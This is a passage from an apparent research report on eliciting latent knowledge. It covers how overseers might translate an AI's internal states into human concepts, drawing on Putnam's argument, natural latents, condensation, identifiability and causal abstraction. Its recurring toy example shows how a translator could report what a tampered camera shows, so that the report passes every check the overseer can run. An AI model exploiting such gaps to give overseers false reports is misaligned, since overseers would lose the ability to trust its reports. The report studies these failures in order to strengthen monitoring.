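Both sides describe the same judgments. On the left, M reads the relabelled text. On the right, the verbalizer is unchanged and the reader's interpretation includes the relabelling, so each candidate account receives the same score as on the left. Monitorability therefore depends on whether the translator's convention agrees with the reader's. It stays the same under every relabelling only if the reader's success doesn't depend on how they interpret the words. For any other reader, some systems have identical reconstruction scores but different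 monitorability, and no reconstruction score can guarantee that the reader can tell true accounts from false ones.

As Denamganaï notes, the result is limited because it compares relabellings of a single system, most of which training would never produce. Among systems that training does produce, better reconstruction might still accompany better monitorability. This is an empirical question, and the theorem shows only that reconstruction alone cannot settle it.

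### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language and the world in 1976. He argued against a form of realism which holds that most objects exist independently of our minds and words, that truth is a correspondence between words and those objects, and that even a theory that passes every test might be false. Button (2013) divides Putnam's arguments into two groups in *The Limits of Realism*.

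One group of arguments shows that if a theory can be made true in one way, it can be made true in many. For example, a theory might consist of the sentences "Ajax is a cat", "Betty is a cat" and "Chad is not a cat". If we reinterpret "Ajax" to name Chad, "Betty" to name Ajax and "Chad" to name Betty, and apply "cat" only to Chad and Ajax, all three sentences are still true, although "cat" now covers one animal that isn't a cat and misses one that is. This works for any theory, as long as the names and predicates are reinterpreted together. Similarly, adding the relabelling σ to a verbalizer and its inverse to a reconstructor changes what the words mean but leaves the round trip intact.

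The other group relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the argument for a consistent theory that has passed every conceivable test and describes an infinite world. By the completeness theorem, some collection of objects makes the theory true. Another theorem guarantees such a collection of the same size as the world, possibly made up entirely of numbers. Matching those objects one to one with the objects in the world gives an interpretation under which the theory is true of the world. A realist who thinks the theory might be false has to explain why that interpretation is not the intended one.

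Training a translator on human answers faces the same difficulty. The human's answers are the theory, the network's internal states are the objects, and training searches for an assignment of words to states that makes the answers true. A large network has far more states than there are answers, so many assignments will work, and some will make even the human's mistakes true. In the extreme case, a translator could predict what the human would say and then look for a pattern in the network that those words could describe. Every answer would be true of something in the network, but the overseer might not learn from any of them what the network represents about the vault. Two people learning each other's languages can both object to a bad translation, but here only the human makes corrections.

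The overseer's problem is in one way narrower than Putnam's, which was how any words come to refer to anything. An overseer can take for granted that "cat" means cat and ask only which internal states go with it. Button also stresses that Putnam never accepted that reference is indeterminate. Putnam thought the conclusion absurd and used it against the kind of realism that led to it. According to *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia, realists must accept either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and be false, or that ordinary words such as "cat" are massively indeterminate.

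The first of those options isn't absurd for an overseer, because a report on the vault can pass every test the overseer knows how to run while the diamond is gone. Putnam later adopted a similar view about theories in general. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he wrote in 2015 that a theory we are entitled to accept might be false with no way to find out, and that his earlier paper had been wrong. He thereby withdrew his conclusion about truth, but the result about shuffling names and predicates is a theorem and still holds.

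### What might pin the words down

The natural response is to require more of a translator than true answers and good reconstruction, and many people have tried. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, and it groups about 90 percent of them by the counterexamples they face. Philosophers answering Putnam have proposed similar constraints.

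Tying some words to things that both the human and the model observe, and working out the rest from there, helps fix meaning only if some of those observations separate the candidate interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in Putnam's unintended interpretation all the observation sentences are true as well. In the toy world, the shared observation is the picture, and the rival reading always matches it. Tying "cat" to the picture would favor the rival, because the honest reading differs from the picture whenever someone has tampered with the camera. A visit to the room while the camera is compromised would separate the two readings.

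**Simplicity.** David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. "Cat" would then mean cats, because the shuffled alternative is arbitrary. Button doubts that anything guarantees a single best set of natural properties, since two quite different sets might each describe the world completely. In the toy world, the honest reading is simpler if the state is stored as (cat, tampered, strain). But the model could instead store (picture, tampered, strain), which represents the same 12 states with no loss of information. The rival reading is then simpler because it uses a single variable, while the honest reading requires computing *picture XOR tampered*. Simplicity therefore favors the honest reading only if the network represents cats more directly than pictures of cats, and representing the picture would obviously help a network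 trained to predict camera footage.

Natural language autoencoders keep their texts readable by starting from human language. Before the verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, both learn from another model's English summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During joint training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the word probabilities it had when joint training began. Šekrst and Geld note that these two measures keep the descriptions in fluent English.

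This works well against wholesale relabelling, because a random σ would replace sensible English with texts the starting verbalizer would almost never have produced, and the penalty would be very large. It works less well against small changes. If the starting verbalizer gave two sentences about the same probability for some activation, exchanging them barely changes the penalty, and those are the cases in which the reader most needs the text to be right. The summaries also describe the conversation and are only a proxy for what the model computes, so they fix the meaning of words such as "trademark" much better than the meaning of words about the model's intentions.

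Denamganaï relates this to earlier work on signalling. In Lewis's account, a signal's meaning is just the convention that sender and receiver settle into. A verbalizer settles into such a convention with its reconstructor during training, but is then used by a human who took no part in that training. Off-belief learning trains agents to send signals with only grounded meanings, so that they can cooperate with partners they have never met. The training of natural language autoencoders includes no comparable step. Denamganaï tested two such systems and found signs of a private convention in one.

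**Causal connections.** Cats sometimes cause people to say "cat", and the objects that a shuffled interpretation assigns to the word usually don't. Button grants that a causal requirement, if it is legitimate, would greatly weaken Putnam's argument, though it is notoriously hard to say which causal connections count. In the toy world, for example, a real cat causes both the *cat* variable and the picture to take the value "yes" while the camera works, so both are causally connected to cats.

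Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. Its sentences contain words such as "causes", which can be reinterpreted like any others. *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes causality as becoming one more relation among many. Timothy Bays, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on the parallel case of set theory, replies that someone who says which interpretations are intended is describing those interpretations, not adding sentences for Putnam to reinterpret.

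Bays's distinction applies well to translators. Adding the sentence "the word 'cat' refers to whatever cats cause" to the training texts achieves little, because a relabelling can change that sentence too. Changing the network's state and observing its behavior avoids this problem, because the result doesn't pass through the translator's words. Interventions are therefore the most promising of these constraints, although they only help if they reach states in which the candidates differ.

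A translation might also have to give the right answers about how things could have been. Putnam proposed shuffling the objects separately in each possible world. Vann McGee objected that a name such as "Ajax" must pick out the same individual in every world where that individual exists, which rules out many of the shuffles. We could similarly require a translator to use one fixed rule for every state, which would exclude a translator that invents a new interpretation for every answer. The rival reading would still pass, because *cat XOR tampered* is a single rule for all 12 states.

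### Generalizing from the cases people can label

These constraints are all meant to make a translator trustworthy in situations that people cannot check. According to one semi-formal argument made in response to ARC's work, no automatic method can guarantee this if it learns only from a limited set of easy cases. The argument is not an impossibility proof.

The argument starts with a yes/no question, such as "is the diamond in the vault?", and a set of easy cases that people can recognize and label without error. A method for ontology identification must find a translator that is safe and that generalizes. A safe translator never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". A translator generalizes if it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. To keep the task fair, the argument is limited to models whose internal computations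 contain something close to the answer.

A method that met both requirements could be applied repeatedly. The translator's new "yes" answers would be certain to be right, so they could be added to the labelled data. The larger set could then be used to train another model and find another translator, which would add at least one more case. If a suitable model can always be found, repeating this process would turn a few labels from ordinary situations into an oracle that answers every case correctly.

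The argument is that this is too good to be true, because people have to decide how to extend their concepts to unfamiliar situations, and they decide according to what they value. For example, a surgical plan might turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all look healthy, but it would starve because it could no longer digest any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the same were done to a diamond. A translator that learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to know that moving or rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is fatal. A translator that refused to answer in strange cases would still have to know which cases are strange in a way that matters. The labels covered only plain factual questions, so it is hard to see where this knowledge could have come from.

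Critics point out that the argument relies heavily on the assumption that a suitable model can always be found. This becomes less plausible as the set of cases grows to include ones where the question has no clear answer. A useful translator could answer only the unambiguous cases and report the rest as unclear, which would be enough for an overseer who only approves plans with a definite "yes".

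Steady improvement also doesn't guarantee progress on hard cases. Suppose a translator can classify essays up to a certain length, and each round adds the rule "if the essay ends in a space, delete the space and try again". Every round lets the translator classify some new essays, but the process can go on forever without classifying one that was hard to begin with.

Another objection is that relabelling one's own conclusions as data cannot create information, so the original labels and assumptions must already have implied any information in the final translator. Defenders of the argument accept this, but reply that the repeated steps might be a slow way to work out what the original data implied, and that nobody has shown how much it implied.

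Perfect safety is also an unrealistic requirement, and the chain does not hold without it. If each new label has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 of them are all correct is about 37 percent. One could require several translators to agree before accepting a label. If two translators each wrongly answer "yes" 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in 10,000 cases. But translators that rely on the same camera will tend to be wrong in the same cases.

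Much of the same conclusion follows from a simpler argument that doesn't use repetition. If two possible worlds agree on all the labelled cases but differ on a new one, a translator that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to the new case. In the toy world, 20 lawful readings fit all the untampered labels. In each tampered state, 10 of them give "yes" and 10 give "no". A translator that can't exclude any of the 20 has to answer "no" in all six tampered states, so it is safe but doesn't generalize.

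The usual reply is that this reasoning would make all learning from examples impossible, yet programs do learn to tell cats from dogs. They do so without an absolute guarantee, by favoring some patterns over others from the start. In the toy world, one could assume that the right reading depends on a single stored variable. If the model stores (cat, tampered, strain), only the honest reading fits both this assumption and the untampered labels, but if it stores (picture, tampered, strain), only the rival does.

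## When a translation is guaranteed to exist

Labels and round trips can help people find a concept in a model only if the model contains it. A model might predict everything people observe and still use hidden variables that do not contain the concept in any form. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a necessary and sufficient condition for ruling this out, and their theorem does not require labels.

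Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice can represent the human and Bob the AI. Both models assign the same joint probabilities to two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two instruments. But each model explains the observables through its own hidden variables, or latents, which need not resemble the other's. The question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

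A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value, so it accounts for everything they have in common. For example, a coin's bias mediates between two batches of flips. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to mediate because a good model should explain how its observables are related. A latent is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. For example, a bicycle's color is redundant across two patches of a photograph if each patch shows it.

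A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Either region is enough to estimate it precisely, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in one region give almost no further information about those in the other.

### Why a mediator contains everything redundant

The theorem depends on the fact that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given a value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. R therefore has a single value for each value of Λ.

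If Alice's latent is natural, then it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines hers.

Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself. Given X₁, X₁ is constant and so independent of X₂, which means the mediation condition holds. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

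### Allowing for error

Real concepts seldom meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Y when X is known. It is zero exactly when X determines Y. The mediation error m is the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the average amount of information X₁ gives about X₂ when Λ is known. It is zero exactly when Λ mediates. The redundancy errors are r₁ = H(R | X₁) and r₂ = H(R | X₂).

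Given Λ, the uncertainty about R has a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would leave:

H(R | Λ) = I(R; X₁ | Λ) + H(R | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most r₁. For the other, whatever X₁ reveals about R it also reveals about R and X₂ together, so

I(R; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(R; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ m + r₂

Adding the two gives H(R | Λ) ≤ m + r₁ + r₂, so small errors in the conditions leave little uncertainty in the translation. Conversely, if every mediator leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then so does each of X₁ and X₂, so both redundancy errors are at most ε.

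### Clean copies and noisy ones

Suppose two cameras film the same room. Each picture shows whether a cat is present, represented by a fair random bit b, and contains one bit of sensor noise. The pictures are X₁ = (b, n₁) and X₂ = (b, n₂), where the noise bits n₁ and n₂ are fair and all three bits are independent. Each picture determines b, and given b only the independent noise remains, so b is a natural latent. Bob may use b, (b, n₁), or all three bits, but he can't leave out b.

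Suppose instead that there is no sensor noise, but each camera shows the wrong value of b 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. The bit b still mediates perfectly, but one picture now leaves H(b | X₁) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about b, out of 1. The bound m + r₁ + r₂ is 0.938 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. If Bob uses the first picture as his latent, he predicts the second picture exactly as well as Alice does, but his latent gives the wrong answer about the cat one time in ten. His model has a variable for what a camera shows but none for the cat, so an overseer would be left with the indirect reading.

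Alice can't solve the problem by choosing a different latent. Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe two simple candidates for any pair of observables. One is a constant, which is perfectly redundant but here has a mediation error of 0.320 bits. The other is a copy of one observable, which mediates perfectly but here has a redundancy error of 0.680 bits.

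More evidence in each part lowers the bound. If X₁ and X₂ each contained five noisy copies of b, one part would leave only 0.043 bits of uncertainty about b, and the bound would fall to 0.086. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a biased die, where treating the rolls as two blocks of 500 should give a much better bound than treating each roll as a separate observable.

The main numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, meaning whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so m = 0. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own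 median exactly, so r₁ is zero and the bound above gives a tighter limit of 0.058 bits.

The median is a coarser concept than the bias. No batch of flips determines the exact bias, so the bias isn't a natural latent in the sense used so far. It is approximately a stochastic natural latent, which meets a weaker condition that, given either batch, the other adds little information about the latent. According to a comment on *$500 Bounty Problem*, the first bit of the bias, which indicates whether it is above or below one half, can be guessed fairly reliably from either batch.

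Until August 2026, it was an open question whether a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell had announced a proof a year earlier, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. *Redux* (Lorell, 2026) proved that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The proof was produced with AI assistance and checked in the proof checker Lean. Commenters cut the constant to 96 and showed that it can't be below 1.948. With a constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.096 bits.

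### What a small error can hide

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small conditional entropy implies a function that translates correctly with high probability. For variables with finitely many values, it does, because a standard inequality shows that the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. At 0.058 bits, the best guess at Carol's median from the bias would be wrong at most 2.9 percent of the time.

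But this is an average over all cases, and overseers care most about rare ones. If someone tampers with a camera one time in 1,000, the entropy of "has anyone tampered?" is only 0.011 bits. A translation that always answers "no" has an error of 0.011 bits, well within a bound of 0.058, and misses every case of tampering. For rare events, the error has to be small compared with the entropy of the concept.

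### A function in one direction

The theorem gives a function from Bob's latent to Alice's, but not from Alice's to Bob's. If Bob uses (b, n₁) and Alice uses b, his latent determines hers, but Alice cannot recover n₁ from b. A round trip needs both latents to be natural. Both then mediate and are redundant, so each determines the other and their values match one to one. In the approximate case, each leaves a bounded uncertainty about the other.

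In this report's own lens reading of the theorem, the function is a get, with Bob's latent as the source and Alice's as the view. Anything else in Bob's latent is residue, and the theorem neither limits its size nor supplies a put. If Bob's latent is (b, n₁), a put can write b and keep n₁ as the complement. But Bob could instead use a latent with three values: "b = 0", "b = 1 and n₁ = 0", and "b = 1 and n₁ = 1". This latent also mediates and determines b, but one value of b corresponds to one source value and the other to two, so no put can satisfy PutPut. If both latents are natural, the lens is bijective and there is no residue.

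### What the theorem takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell let the agents make different predictions about observables other than X₁ and X₂. But an AI may well predict better than people do about X₁ and X₂ too. Suppose people think each camera is wrong 1 percent of the time, while the AI knows the rate is 10 percent. By the people's estimate, one picture leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the cat, so "cat" looks close to natural. The true figure is 0.469 bits, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

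What counts as observable also varies between agents. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which was latent for most astronomers but observable for Johann Galle once he had access to his telescope. This matters because exact redundancy means that anyone who knows X₁ can work out the concept from it, so an overseer who can see X₁ doesn't need to ask the model. But the theorem requires only that both models include X₁ and agree on its probabilities, so X₁ could be what a visitor to the room would find, even if nobody visits.

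The agents must also split the observables in the same way. The two noisy-sensor cameras produce the four bits b, n₁, b and n₂. If one part holds both copies of b and the other holds both noise bits, the parts are independent and the only natural latent is a constant, so b is no longer natural even though the data are the same.

A poor choice of observables can even favor the wrong concept. Suppose one intruder controls both cameras, so that each shows *cat XOR tampered* plus its own sensor noise. Each picture determines this value, and given the value the pictures are independent, so the rival reading of "cat" is a natural latent. The honest reading is not, because it is neither redundant nor a mediator. The theorem then guarantees only that a good predictor represents what the cameras show. To make the honest reading natural, the overseer would need two observables that each reveal the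 cat whatever happens to the cameras, perhaps what a visitor would see and what a microphone would pick up.

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. For example, two cameras with independent 10 percent errors can show any combination of pictures. The only quantity that both pictures determine is therefore a constant, and a constant doesn't mediate between them. Even when a natural latent exists, it is specific to a particular body of data. *A visual guide to natural latents* uses a sample of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips, in which species is a natural latent because height and color each reveal it. If someone painted all the tulips blue, the model would have to change.

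The theorem also proves that a function exists but gives no method for finding or computing it. Because the theorem places no limit on computation, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of X₁, which would still determine b even if extracting b might take longer than the age of the universe. In a neural network, nobody has marked which activations make up "Bob's latent", so an overseer who picks a set of activations has to check that they mediate between the observables, or the error m may be large. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

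### Concepts that come in pieces

A natural latent captures what all the observables share, but when there are many observables, some information is common to only a few of them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers such cases. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better. In the mathematics, the questions are observables, the notebooks are latents, and the amount of text is measured in entropy.

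The cost can never be lower than the joint entropy of the observables in question. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set of observables. The two cameras with sensor noise show how this favors one arrangement over others:

| Arrangement of the latents | Cost for X₁ (bits) | Cost for X₂ (bits) | Cost for both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent holding b, n₁ and n₂ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
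| Separate latents (b, n₁) and (b, n₂) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared latent b, with n₁ and n₂ separate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A single latent makes simple questions inefficient to answer, and separate latents store b twice. Only the third arrangement is perfect, and its shared latent is the natural latent.

In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) give a richer example with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has latents for each cluster's center, for each group's center and for the shape that all the clusters share. They explain that in a perfect condensation, any one observable must determine all the latents that contribute both to it and to at least one other observable, which is a form of redundancy.

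Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to two perfect condensations of the same observables. A latent in one condensation and all the latents above it, meaning those that contribute to the same observables and more, together determine the corresponding group of latents in the other condensation, and are determined by it. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case.

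The match becomes looser when the condensations are imperfect. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) considers two agents that summarize a random walk at different scales and cut the timeline at different points. Their latents can't match one to one because the cuts differ, but he expects a few of one agent's latents to determine each of the other's, to a good approximation. An overseer who looked for a single counterpart to each human concept would miss this kind of translation.

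Demski points out that perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately. The toy world from earlier sections is an example, if the observables are the cat, the tampering and the picture. The picture is *cat XOR tampered*, and with tampering half the time, any two of these bits are independent, although any two determine the third. A shared latent would have to be a function of each of two independent bits, so it could only be a constant. Without a shared latent, storing the three observables takes 3 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2. Demski adds that condensation accounts for the effort of retrieving information but not the effort of computing with it.

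### Recovering variables up to a rotation

Natural latents and condensation concern what a model must contain, but a network might still store it in a hard-to-read form. Identifiability results address this by giving conditions under which training must recover the world's own hidden variables. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove such a result in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* for LeJEPA, a method that trains a network on pairs of related views, such as two frames of a video. The method pulls the two representations in each pair together while keeping the overall distribution of representations close to a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction.

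In this setting, hidden variables z produce the observations through an unknown function, which may be highly nonlinear. If the variables are independent standard Gaussians, and each view's variables are a shrunken copy of the other's plus Gaussian noise, the best possible representation is h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. If each hidden variable has correlation ρ between the two views, the linear part of a representation has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Any nonlinear distortion therefore lowers the correlation, and training penalizes it.

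Conversely, when the hidden variables are independent, have the same distribution in both views and change by additive noise, the representation is guaranteed to be linear in them only if they are Gaussian. The guarantee weakens gradually as training falls further short of the optimum. In experiments that met the assumptions, the method recovered up to 1,024 hidden variables with R² above 0.999.

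Allowing only rotations leaves far less ambiguity than the arbitrary relabellings that reconstruction permits. Suppose "cat" and "tampered" are both continuous variables, and people label the value of "cat" only in states without tampering. If any linear reading were allowed, *cat + α × tampered* would fit the labels for every α, because "tampered" is always zero in those states. But a reading that corresponds to one coordinate of a rotation must have variance 1 over all states, and this one has variance 1 + α², so α must be 0. The assumptions therefore rule out a linear version of the rival reading, even though no tampered states were labelled. They don't cover a camera that is either tampered with or not, because an on/off variable isn't Gaussian.

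The result also requires that the observations determine the hidden variables, so that a network can undo the unknown function. Otherwise, fixing the rotation isn't enough. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies the common factor model, in which each observed variable is a weighted sum of a few shared factors plus its own noise. In this model, the factors' values remain indeterminate even when the number of factors is known and the rotation is fixed. The cameras with 10 percent errors have the same limitation, because someone who knows exactly how a cat affects each picture still can't always tell from the pictures whether a cat is there.

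## Whether the translation still holds when the state changes

The lens laws test a translation only against changes that its own put function makes, which is how the rival reading passes them. A stricter test uses changes with a meaning of their own, such as turning the camera a little to the left. Let t be an ordinary-language description of such a change. Let f′ carry it out on the AI's states and f on states in the human's terms. The translation c from AI states to human states should then satisfy

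c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

for every change t and every state s′. On the left, the AI's state changes and c translates the result. On the right, c translates the original state and the human's model makes the change. If both routes always give the same result, the translation *commutes* with the change. In this report's own lens reading, PutGet is the special case in which t is "make the view v" and f′ is the put function.

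Christiano arrived at this condition by thinking about which states are close together. A state with a real cat is close to states in which the cat sits somewhere else, and a state with a hacked camera is close to states with a slightly different hack, including some with a visible glitch in the footage. The intended map gives nearby states similar descriptions. The indirect map translates a perfect hack as a real cat but a nearby hack with a glitch as a hacked camera, so a tiny change in the model's state changes the description a lot.

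### Repairing the camera

In the twelve-state world, c and t already stand for the cat and the tampering, so get stands for the translation and repair for the change. A repair removes any tampering with the camera and leaves everything else alone: repair(c, t, m) = (c, no, m). On the human side, repairing a camera doesn't change whether there is a cat, so the answer to "is there a cat?" should stay the same. The condition is get(repair(s)) = get(s).

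| State before the repair | Honest reading, before → after | Rival reading, before → after | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sound camera | yes → yes | yes → yes | 3 |
| No cat, sound camera | no → no | no → no | 3 |
| Cat, tampered camera | yes → yes | no → yes | 3 |
| No cat, tampered camera | no → no | yes → no | 3 |

The honest reading commutes with the repair in all 12 states, and the rival fails in all six tampered ones. The test is powerful when combined with labels. Of the 64 readings that fit correct labels for the untampered states, only the honest one commutes with the repair, because a reading that commutes must give each tampered state the same answer as its repaired version, which has a correct label. Nobody has to know whether a cat is present in any tampered state. They only have to know that repairs don't move cats. (These calculations, like the others on the toy world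 below, are original to this report.)

Other changes can favor the wrong reading. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose defining interpretability by four symmetries. One of them, *inference equivariance*, is the same commuting condition with the model's own prediction as the change. Translating the input and then predicting with the human's mental model must give the same result as letting the AI model predict and then translating its output. Suppose the toy model predicts the camera's picture, and the human believes that cameras show what is in the room. A human given only the rival reading predicts the picture correctly in all 12 states, but one given only the honest reading does so only in the six untampered states.

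Barbiero and colleagues regard inference equivariance as essential but insufficient. Checking it on every input is infeasible even for 10-by-10 black-and-white images, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Even a user who can predict the model's outputs may not understand its internal behavior. Another of their symmetries requires the model's variables to mean the same thing as the human's. This requirement is reasonable, but it restates the goal of ontology identification and leaves open how to check it.

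### What counts as a repair inside the model

Christiano found the commuting condition appealing but could not turn it into a method. Applying it requires knowing what "repair the camera" does to the model's internal state, and nobody has labeled that operation, just as nobody has labeled "cat". If f′ has to be learned along with c, training may produce an f′ that goes through the indirect map, applying the human's idea of a repair to whatever the predicted video seems to show.

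The toy world has a false repair of this kind:

false-repair(c, t, m) = (c XOR t, no, m)

This operation leaves the picture unchanged and moves a cat into or out of the room to match it. Like a real repair, it always leaves the camera sound and does nothing if the camera was already sound. But the rival reading commutes with it in all 12 states, while the honest reading fails to commute in the six tampered ones. An overseer who mistook this operation for a repair would therefore pick the wrong reading.

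The same trick works for any relabelling σ of the AI's states. If c commutes with f′, then c ∘ σ commutes with σ⁻¹ ∘ f′ ∘ σ. This is Putnam's shuffle again, except that it reinterprets the changes as well as the names. The commuting condition therefore helps only if something other than the translation determines f′.

Christiano thought that assumptions like "a small change in the world alters only a few of the model's variables" were very brittle. For example, if the toy model stores (picture, tampered, strain), the false repair of a tampered camera alters one variable, while the real repair alters two because the picture must also change.

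A more reliable option is to record the model's state before and after a technician repairs a real camera. The change in state then comes from the model itself, provided that its state reflects the repair correctly. This works only for tampering that people know how to find and undo.

### Matching two models by how they change

An agent's own actions can also fix the meaning of a change, and de Blanc's search for maps between the four-cell and five-cell corridors relied on them. The commands "move left" and "move right" are the same in both models, and each model has a table Tˣ of the probabilities with which action x leads from one cell to another. If φ translates from the new model to the old one and φ⁻¹ translates back (despite its name, it need not be an exact inverse), then the search tries to make

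φ⁻¹ ∘ T₀ˣ ∘ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

Translating to the old model, acting there and translating back should give nearly the same result as acting in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent sees. The search adds up the mismatches, using Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far one probability distribution is from another, and adjusts both maps to reduce the total. It doesn't directly reward a good round trip, so the near-identity round trip that de Blanc reported was a by-product of reducing these mismatches.

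The published maps commute with movement only roughly, because a shorter corridor can't reproduce every step of a longer one. In the five-cell model, moving right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. Multiplying out de Blanc's matrices shows that translating to the four-cell model, moving right there, and translating back reaches the fourth cell with probability only 0.36, and overshoots to the right-hand end with probability 0.50.

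Another approach measures how badly two ontologies fit together. In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Stuart Armstrong (2021) gives each model a set of features and a probability distribution over possible worlds. A relation r links worlds in one model to corresponding worlds in the other. If r matches the two distributions exactly, both models are consistent views of a single underlying model. Often no exact match exists. The ideal gas laws, for example, only approximate a model of bouncing atoms.

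Armstrong's theorem covers an imperfect relation r between two models, as long as every world that is possible in one model is related to a possible world in the other. For any α between 0 and 1, some underlying model differs from the old model's probabilities by α × L(r) and from the new model's by (1 − α) × L(r). Here L(r) is the smallest total mismatch, and each difference is a sum of absolute differences in probability. Setting α = 0 treats the old model as correct and the new one as an approximation. Armstrong suggests L(r) as a measure of how severe an ontology change is, but notes that it can be low just because the situations in which the models differ are unlikely.

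L(r) can be low even when r is the wrong relation. In the toy world, the relation that pairs (c, t, m) with (c XOR t, t, m) has L(r) = 0, because all 12 states are equally likely and any one-to-one pairing preserves their probabilities. This relation is the relabelling that turns "cat" into the rival reading. The repair test detects that error, which can't be detected from the probabilities alone.

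Delta lenses and edit lenses also work with changes. If "Jo" replaces "Chris" in the address book, the user may have corrected a name and want to keep the web address, or may have deleted one person and added another. An ordinary put function gives the same result in both cases. In a *delta lens*, the get function turns each change from source s to source s₁ into a change from get(s) to get(s₁), and the put function turns a change of view into a change of source. Doing nothing must translate to doing nothing, and translating two successive changes as one must give the same result as translating each in turn. An *edit lens* translates commands such as "delete the third entry". Carrying out a command on one side and its translation on the other must leave the two sides consistent.

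The rival reading can also satisfy the delta lens laws. If the room is empty and the camera has been tampered with, repairing the camera translates to "the cat vanished", which correctly connects the rival reading's answer before the repair to its answer after. But this translation would at least alert an overseer, who knows that repairing a camera doesn't make a cat vanish.

### Causal abstraction

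In research on neural networks, the most developed version of the commuting condition is *causal abstraction*, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides some of the rules, for instance by fixing a variable at 1. For a causal model M, Run(M) is the list of the final values of all its variables.

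Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017. An *exact transformation* from a low-level model L to a high-level model H is a pair of maps. The map τ takes low-level values to high-level values, and ω takes low-level interventions to high-level ones, such that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

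for every intervention i that ω covers. Here L_i is the low-level model after the intervention i. Both maps must reach everything on the high-level side that they are meant to describe. The map τ plays the role of c, and ω records which change inside the network counts as which change in human terms, so Christiano's difficulty reappears as the problem of finding ω.

Beckers and Halpern's *constructive abstraction* (2019) is stricter. Each high-level variable must have its own group of low-level variables that determines its value, and no two groups may overlap. Some low-level variables may belong to no group.

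An *interchange intervention* runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the internal state from the source run into the base run. The new values come from a run of the network, so researchers don't have to invent them by hand.

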